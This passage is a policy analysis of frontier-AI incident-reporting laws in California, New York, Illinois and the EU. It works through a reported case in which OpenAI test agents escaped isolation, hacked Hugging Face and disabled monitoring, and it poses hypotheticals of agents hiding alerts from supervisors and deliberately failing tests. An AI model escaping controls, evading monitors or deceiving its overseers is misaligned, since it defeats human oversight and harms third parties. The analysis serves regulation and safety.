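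Under the part on catastrophic risk, more than $1 billion in property damage qualifies even if no one is injured. It is less clear whether smaller harms from the same kind of danger count. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed ten people, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, though on a smaller scale than feared. The developer could reply that the law defines the risk as one of more than 50 casualties, so ten deaths do not meet the definition. The developer's reading seems closer to the text.

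The part on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, not property damage alone. If an agent escaped from its developer and destroyed $900 million worth of business records without hurting anyone, the incident would fall outside this part, and the loss would be too small for the part on catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois acts also don't define "loss of control." The phrase presumably covers an agent that ignores an order to stop, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that completes its assigned task by forbidden means.

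Only the part on deception requires no harm, so it is the only part that could reliably produce an early warning. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so a model that deceives a user or another company does not trigger it. The exception for tests is sensible, since developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. But the behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

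Amendments in September 2025 narrowed SB 53's reporting duty. According to the committee's analysis, one amendment limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". The staff did not name the categories, but they are very probably the ones on model weights and loss of control, the only parts of the definition that mention death or bodily injury. Other amendments narrowed the duty indirectly. They removed models below the compute threshold, for which the final law only encourages reports. They also added exclusions from "catastrophic risk", which narrowed the two parts of the definition that use that term.

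In the same analysis, the staff explained that a developer would have to alert law enforcement immediately if, for instance, it detected that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the narrower final definition, such a discovery is a critical safety incident only if the weapon has harmed people or the model also deceived its developer. Otherwise, SB 53's incident rules would not require the developer to call the police, though a responsible company would do so anyway.

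### Who reports, to whom and by when

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. In California, they report to the Office of Emergency Services. The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers do not have to explain the cause, how long they took to notice the incident, or what they have changed since, so the reports are more useful for warning the state than for learning from incidents. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

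California requires the developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four parts of the definition involve harm that has already happened, so the shorter deadline matters mainly when an incident is still under way.

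Members of the public can report through the same channel. The committee's staff presented this as the mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting that the California working group had recommended. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public. A company that an AI agent had hacked would presumably have to report as a member of the public.

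Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but other developers are not among the listed recipients. Before sharing a report, the attorney general or the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

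From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Keeping the report both anonymous and useful will be hard, because there are so few frontier developers that a reader might guess which one had an incident. Removing enough detail to prevent guessing may leave too little to learn from.

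California may also accept federal reporting in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter and it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule meets California's reporting requirement by following it, and breaks California law if it doesn't. The committee's staff thought this might lay the groundwork for a national standard. But the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports.

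New York closed that gap by requiring developers who use the federal route to send the state copies at the same time. It also set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The original RAISE Act had the same deadline, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill. Her compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replaced much of the text but kept several provisions, evidently including the deadline.

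The two states also start the reporting period at different points. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by leaving its internal investigation open. California's period starts with "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when a company knew. A large developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, although they have the same duty to report.

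The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred. They must send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and both must review it. As in the other states, the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the 24-hour rule applies if there is imminent danger to life. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the federal rule also requires independent audits, so a federal rule is less likely to qualify. It is unclear when the duty to report begins. Davis Wright Tremaine listed incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028, but the act's reporting section, unlike its section on frameworks, has no start date.

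| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
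| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Conditions for a federal substitute | Equivalent or stricter reporting | Equivalent or stricter reporting, with copies to the state | Equivalent or stricter reporting, and independent audits |

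New York and Illinois also require their yearly reports to include any changes officials recommend to the law, so the reports could help legislators revise the definition. California's reporting section has no such requirement.

A 15-day deadline is too long for stopping an attack that lasts a weekend, and it may be too short for finding out why a model misbehaved. The 72-hour rule makes more sense as a warning, because a developer can report the basic facts and amend them later. But a short deadline helps only with events that the law requires developers to report.

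### Three cases in which nobody is hurt

If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers, the developer could not recall the copy, as with an open release. None of the three states would require a report until the developer learned that the theft had led to an injury. Any government would want to hear about the theft within hours, and by the time of an injury, a warning would have lost most of its value. A large developer's framework has to describe how it protects its weights, so an attorney general could investigate whether the company had followed it, but only after learning of the theft.

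Suppose that, outside any test, an agent that writes code inside the company deletes the alerts its own actions set off, so that its supervisors believe it is behaving normally. This comes close to the deception part of the definition, but it counts only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could say that the agent took a shortcut on a dull task that had nothing to do with weapons or mass harm. A regulator could reply that a model able to hide its actions from its monitors during a dull task could also do so during a dangerous one. The regulator has the better argument if the model is highly capable, but the developer can avoid the discussion by deciding not to report the incident.

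In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Whether this met the definition depends on exactly how the agents behaved and what risk their behaviour revealed. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot find out from California's records whether OpenAI filed one.

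In the last case, a near miss, a monitoring system detects and blocks an agent's attempt to reach an outside network, and engineers fix the weakness the same day. The developer doesn't have to report this because it involved no injury or deception. The event might appear in the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send confidentially to all three states. But the company could leave it out, because those summaries cover its assessments rather than individual events. Another developer with the same weakness would not be told about the incident.

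### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then entered those of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or applications.

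OpenAI announced the "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* repeats OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This happened despite the formal response plans OpenAI had described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), published eight months before the attack. OpenAI said the plans included protocols for AI safety incidents, escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute found no published Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

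In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 26 August it published a fuller account of what had happened. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

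#### Why the incident fell below the threshold

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is clear for most of the definition. None of the published accounts mentions an injury, which rules out the parts on weights and loss of control. The hack does fit two of the listed causes of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but access to five datasets falls far short of the $1 billion damage threshold.

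The part on deception is more debatable. The agents clearly got round OpenAI's controls, and an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is fair evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not their honesty. But it is unclear whether they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or broke out while nobody was watching. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but his allegation is about its models in general.

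The result would have been the same under New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force. The act uses the same four-part definition as California's law, so its 72-hour deadline would never have started. Its reasonable-belief rule might have made it slightly harder for OpenAI to delay reporting if there had been signs of deception, but the rule does not lower the threshold. The result would also have been the same in Illinois.

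Wiener, who wrote SB 53, criticised Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law, and Pho reports Wiener's view that the governor should have gone with the original draft. SB 1047 would have reached further in some respects. According to the committee's staff summary, it required cybersecurity safeguards before training began and set penalties for a first offence of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training if a model caused theft or an imminent risk to public safety. But these provisions dealt with preventing harm and penalising those who caused it. For reporting, the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 probably mattered more than the veto. Without the words on death and bodily injury, SB 53's loss-of-control provision would have covered the attack.

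#### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. By then there had been a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A coalition of 15 states also sent a letter demanding information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania is not among the three states with a frontier reporting law, so such a letter was one of the few tools its attorney general had.

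On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. A public nuisance is interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither law was written for AI, and the caption does not cite SB 53.

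California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. He lists similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the Hugging Face incident came to light, including attacks on software code databases and on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

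According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas largely with published material, blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, and a "loss of control" could be anything from a serious intrusion to an agent that briefly exceeded its permissions. Even so, the state learned of the undisclosed incidents only by investigating.

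OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that strengthens the case for a reporting duty that covers all of them, though it also makes it harder to blame OpenAI alone.

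The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who had read a misleading statement, the total would be far larger. The orders probably matter more for future safety than the penalties, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

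The lawsuit shows that a company can face serious legal consequences for an incident that SB 53 does not require it to report, but it is a poor substitute for reporting. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the complaint, and during that time the attorney general had to negotiate for facts that a reporting law could have required from the start.

### Near misses and broader definitions

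The strongest reason to require reports of near misses is that they often have the same causes as disasters but are much more common. An agent that escapes a test and reads five datasets may have used a weakness that would let another agent shut down a hospital's network. If the law only covers incidents that injure people, regulators lose the chance to learn from such cases before anyone is hurt. Ziosi and co-authors expect incidents of unauthorised access to become more frequent and consequential, and they write that one of California's tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information about serious ones. Under the current definition, California's first yearly summary could give false reassurance by truthfully recording no critical safety incidents for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack.

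But a broader definition could produce more reports than officials can use. Suppose ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year. A small team could read 800 short statements but could not investigate each one. If the law covered every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, a single incident with hundreds of agents might produce thousands of reports. The serious ones would be harder to find, which is why Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow definition. Ziosi and co-authors also list how to sort incident information among the choices that California must make early.

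Defensive under-reporting is harder to solve because adding staff does not help. All three states start their deadlines when the developer learns of an incident, and none of the reporting sections requires developers to look for incidents. A company with poor monitoring therefore has less to report than a careful one, and a broader definition would widen that gap. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its reporting section does not bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

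Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October statement about disabled monitoring and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about dozens of incidents, so withholding information did not protect it either. What a company concludes from the case may depend on how likely it thinks an investigation is.

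A legislature could reduce the conflict by protecting near-miss reports from use as evidence of fault, much as aviation does, while leaving companies fully liable for harm and for concealment. But a company might label a serious failure a near miss to get the protection, so the law would again need to define the boundary carefully.

Some broader definitions carry less risk of overload or concealment than others. Removing the injury requirement for stolen weights would add few reports, since such thefts are presumably rare, and each one would matter a great deal. The same is true when a model leaves its developer's systems and enters someone else's. Such an intrusion is also hard to conceal because the victim can report it, as Hugging Face could have done when it discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. The case for covering both kinds of event is strong, and proposals to amend SB 53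 have already followed the attack.

Near misses that a company catches internally are the hardest incidents to include in a reporting requirement. They are the most numerous and the easiest to hide, and reporting them urgently has little value because the danger has passed. A periodic summary listing them by cause would work better than a 72-hour report. Large developers already file a confidential summary every quarter, and a legislature could require it to list near misses without creating a new procedure.

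## How the EU names sources of risk in its rules

The US state laws start from a short list of catastrophes. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires developers to look for what could cause one. Under Article 55, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". The link between risk factors and legal duties is therefore explicit in the Act, while readers of the US laws have to infer it.

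Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or combined with others. This is close to the definition of a risk factor in the international assessments, and Bengio also chaired one of the Code's working groups. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) had already catalogued such sources to inform EU standards and codes, though it is unclear how much the drafters relied on it.

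### What counts as a systemic risk

Under the Act, a systemic risk has three elements. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the companies that build products on a model. Bengio's assessments use the term more narrowly, for effects such as job losses, while the EU's term also covers weapons and loss of control.

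The definition doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or that the harm come from a single incident. A year of small thefts by AI agents, or of deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice, could therefore qualify in the EU, though probably not under SB 53. But a developer could argue that older, weaker models would have done the same harm, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

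Article 51 brings a model under these rules in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can adjust the criteria without a new law, and that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Second, the Commission can designate a model, for example after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* gives some of the criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's size, the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users. The number of users is a cross-cutting risk factor because any fault can do more damage in a widely used model.

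The EU AI Act has no revenue test, so a start-up that earns too little to face SB 53's heavier duties would still face the Act's if it offered a sufficiently powerful model in the EU.

### The Code's 37 sources

The preamble to the Act describes some influences on systemic risk in general terms, including a model's reliability, security, autonomy and access to tools (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*). An appendix to the Code turns these into a list of 37 sources. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its setup and surroundings allow it to do. The Code groups affordances with the context in which people use the model. The split between the table's last two columns is an interpretation, since the Code does not separate cross-cutting sources from the rest.

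| Group | Number of sources | Linked mainly to one hazard | Relevant to several hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking; helping to acquire weapons | Acting autonomously; evading human oversight; using tools |
| Propensities | 10 | Discriminatory bias | Pursuing goals nobody intended; unreliable performance; colluding with other models |
| Affordances and context of use | 13 | None clearly | Number of users; removable safeguards; weak security; how the developer releases the model |

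Several entries match the official lists of risk factors, including autonomy, poor explainability and the way a developer releases a model. But the Code's list omits competitive pressure and the lack of standards. The Code mentions unreliable testing elsewhere, as a reason for developers to interpret test results cautiously. The omissions make some sense because the Code governs how a company assesses its own model, and a single company can't eliminate competition. Still, the EU's rules cover technical risk factors much more fully than social ones. The Code's main response to commercial pressure is a promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by giving safety staff enough independence to challenge decisions.

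### Finding risks beyond the four specified ones

Every developer that follows the Code must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must then look for other risks, starting by listing those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Samwald and colleagues give examples that SB 53's definition omits, such as sexual images of children, damage to public mental health and discrimination. The developer also has to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models, so one company's accident should affect what its competitors examine. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones meet the legal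 definition.

Suppose millions of people use a model for emotional support. The developer might list harm to public mental health as a candidate risk. Several sources of risk would be present, including the model's ability to persuade, its tendency to state falsehoods, its large number of users and its use for a purpose it does not suit. The developer would also ask whether the harm grows with the model's reach and whether anyone could reverse it. If the risk met the definition, the developer would have to write scenarios for it, test for it and decide whether it was acceptable, just as it does for the four specified risks.

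The sources help a developer notice risks that are not on an official list. But the list of sources is explicitly open-ended, and the developer decides which candidate risks to keep. The developer must describe its process to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so an official could question a suspiciously short list of risks.

### A tendency to deceive, from identification to mitigation

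The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This includes recognising a test and deliberately doing badly on it. Deception appears in the Code's descriptions of both loss of control and harmful manipulation, so even a developer that finds no additional risks has to consider it. The developer might write a scenario in which an AI agent doing research inside the company hides failed safety checks from its supervisors.

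To analyse the risk, the developer gathers outside evidence, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. The Code requires testing methods that minimise deception by the model, because it could invalidate the tests for every other hazard. Testers should have suitable access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

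The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Levels based on propensities are optional. A developer could therefore set a level for a model's ability to fool its monitors without setting one for how often it does so. The decision must include a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for safeguards that a model might circumvent.

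If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. It could remove training data that might teach misleading reasoning, monitor the model's outputs, limit who can use the model, or make the monitoring harder to subvert. Each option has limits. As an example of a limitation developers should report, Samwald and colleagues note that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. After reducing the risk, the developer repeats the whole assessment.

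The sequence is more demanding than SB 53's requirement to describe an "approach" to thresholds and safeguards.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code adds deadlines. These start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
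|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

In its first report, the developer must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause and mention any related pattern the developer has noticed, such as a series of near misses. California requires much less. The EU also requires developers to report the theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt, and the lack of such a requirement is one of the clearest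 gaps in the state laws.

The rules allow more time to report a death than a cyberattack, possibly because officials can still limit an attack or a power failure while it is happening, and so need to know sooner. That would fit the use of reports as warnings.

#### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the cybersecurity category, which does not require an injury. Under that category, OpenAI had five days to report the attack after learning that its models were involved.

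It is harder to say whether the Act covered the models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market. According to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" was responsible for much of the activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that duties tied to market release may not cover models still in testing.

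One argument for a duty to report is that Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of models as well as their release and use, and the Code's signatories promise to report incidents throughout a model's life. However, this wording could be read as covering only models that eventually reach the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The argument for a duty is strongest if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market. A duty to report an attack by unreleased models alone would be more doubtful.

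OpenAI filed a serious incident report, apparently about this attack, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether it had to. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. The EU's categories are broader than California's, but companies can still dispute which incidents they cover.

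### What the Code requires beyond disclosure

The most important thing the Code adds to disclosure is a promise not to proceed with an unacceptable model. This promise resembles the Seoul promise that SB 53 left out, and it covers development and internal use as well as release. But it falls short of a fixed safety standard because each developer sets its own criteria for what is unacceptable.

The Code also requires independent outside testing before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer searches for qualified testers and finds none. After release, the developer must give independent researchers free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. The developer's security must withstand, among other threats, about ten experienced hackers with several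 months and a budget of up to €1 million. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt from the security requirements.

The EU relies less on publication than the US does. Developers send the AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model, including random samples from their tests. They only have to publish summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. This gives the regulator much better evidence than SB 53 does, but may give independent scientists less.

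The Code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. By August 2025 its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta had refused to sign. Developers that refuse must still meet the duties in the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

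### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts fining proceedings, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces it.

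The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

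In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He also mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

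A few days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. These are upstream conditions that affect many hazards, so the investigation itself takes a risk-factor approach.

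No fine, restriction or recall had been publicly reported by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office has already shown that it can press companies for more than they volunteer. But if the research exemption covers internal testing, the Office may have limited authority over the activity that caused the attacks.

Staffing is another constraint. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández gave a similar figure in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* for everyone in the Office who worked on AI safety. These staff may have to judge detailed technical reports from companies with far larger research teams.

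### The 2026 amendments

Days before the enforcement powers began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed many rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used as safety parts in products, until December 2027 or August 2028. But it left Articles 51, 55 and 101 and Annex XIII unchanged, so the duties for models with systemic risk, the criteria for identifying those models and the fines remain.

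The amendments affect the Code more directly. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the law. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, but the change makes it clearer that a signatory that follows the Code can still be held responsible for its conduct.

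The AI Office also gained powers over AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, if the same company or group develops both the product and the model behind it. It can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and make a company's promises binding. These powers don't extend to a model that exists only in a research environment. The amendments entitle the AI Office to adequate resources, but the size of its staff still depends on the EU's normal budget negotiations.

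### Whether the Code is too heavy or too vague

Critics have objected to the Code's burden and its wording. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. The Code's demands are extensive, since a developer may have to write scenarios, pay for outside tests, keep records for ten years and update its report on a leading model every six months.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute website, the drafters responded to concerns about burden by saying that the chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under the Code, effort should be proportionate to the risk, small companies can file simpler reports, and companies have reduced duties for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones. The final chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), though fewer commitments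 do not necessarily mean less work. A company can also use much of the same material in several jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws on both the Code and SB 53.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also offers some support for the Code's choice of measures. It surveyed 76 experts about 27 possible measures, and three stood out: incident reports combined with sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The Code includes versions of all three. But the survey measured expert opinion, so it cannot show that the measures reduce harm or are worth their cost.

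The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer because much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "state of the art". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which does little to help a developer decide how much testing is enough. Samwald and colleagues argue that AI develops too quickly for fixed wording, and that readers should interpret the Code flexibly, in light of its purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless called the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from developers.

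Both views are reasonable, because the Code is precise about deadlines, access and paperwork but leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Vague wording is less harmful here than in SB 53, since the AI Office can demand a full justification and challenge it. That advantage depends on whether the Office has enough skilled staff to recognise a poor justification and uses its powers when it finds one.

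## The objection that these duties are procedural

A developer could obey SB 53 in full without making its models any less dangerous. It could write a framework that covers each of the law's ten subjects with a paragraph of generalities, sets the danger threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, and calls for a few days of testing before each release. It would then follow this framework exactly, summarise the tests in a transparency report, and tell the state about every event that meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

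Critics object that SB 53's duties are procedural. Developers have to write, publish, follow and report things, but they don't have to reach any level of safety. The advocacy group ARI made the fullest version of the case in November 2025, when it called the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It noted that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent", while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

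### Regulating a company's planning

Governments used this kind of law long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe what a company does, such as installing a particular filter. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based rules apply to planning. They require the company to study its hazards, write procedures to control them and usually follow those procedures, but the company decides what the procedures contain.

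One of their examples is meat safety. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told processors to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where each hazard could be controlled, and set their own limit for each point. Rules for chemical plants took a similar approach after the 1984 accident at Bhopal, in India, killed more than 2,000 people.

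The three state laws are largely management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer classified disclosure rules by their purpose, and they considered a disclosure rule meant to make managers pay more attention to the harm they cause an elementary form of management-based regulation. The duty to write and follow a framework goes well beyond such a rule. Incident reporting is closer to plain disclosure.

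According to Coglianese and Lazer, this approach makes most sense when results are expensive to measure and when companies or their technology vary too much for one prescribed method. Frontier AI fits both conditions because nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and developers' techniques change within months. On this account, procedural duties can be the right tool, not just a cautious first step towards something stronger.

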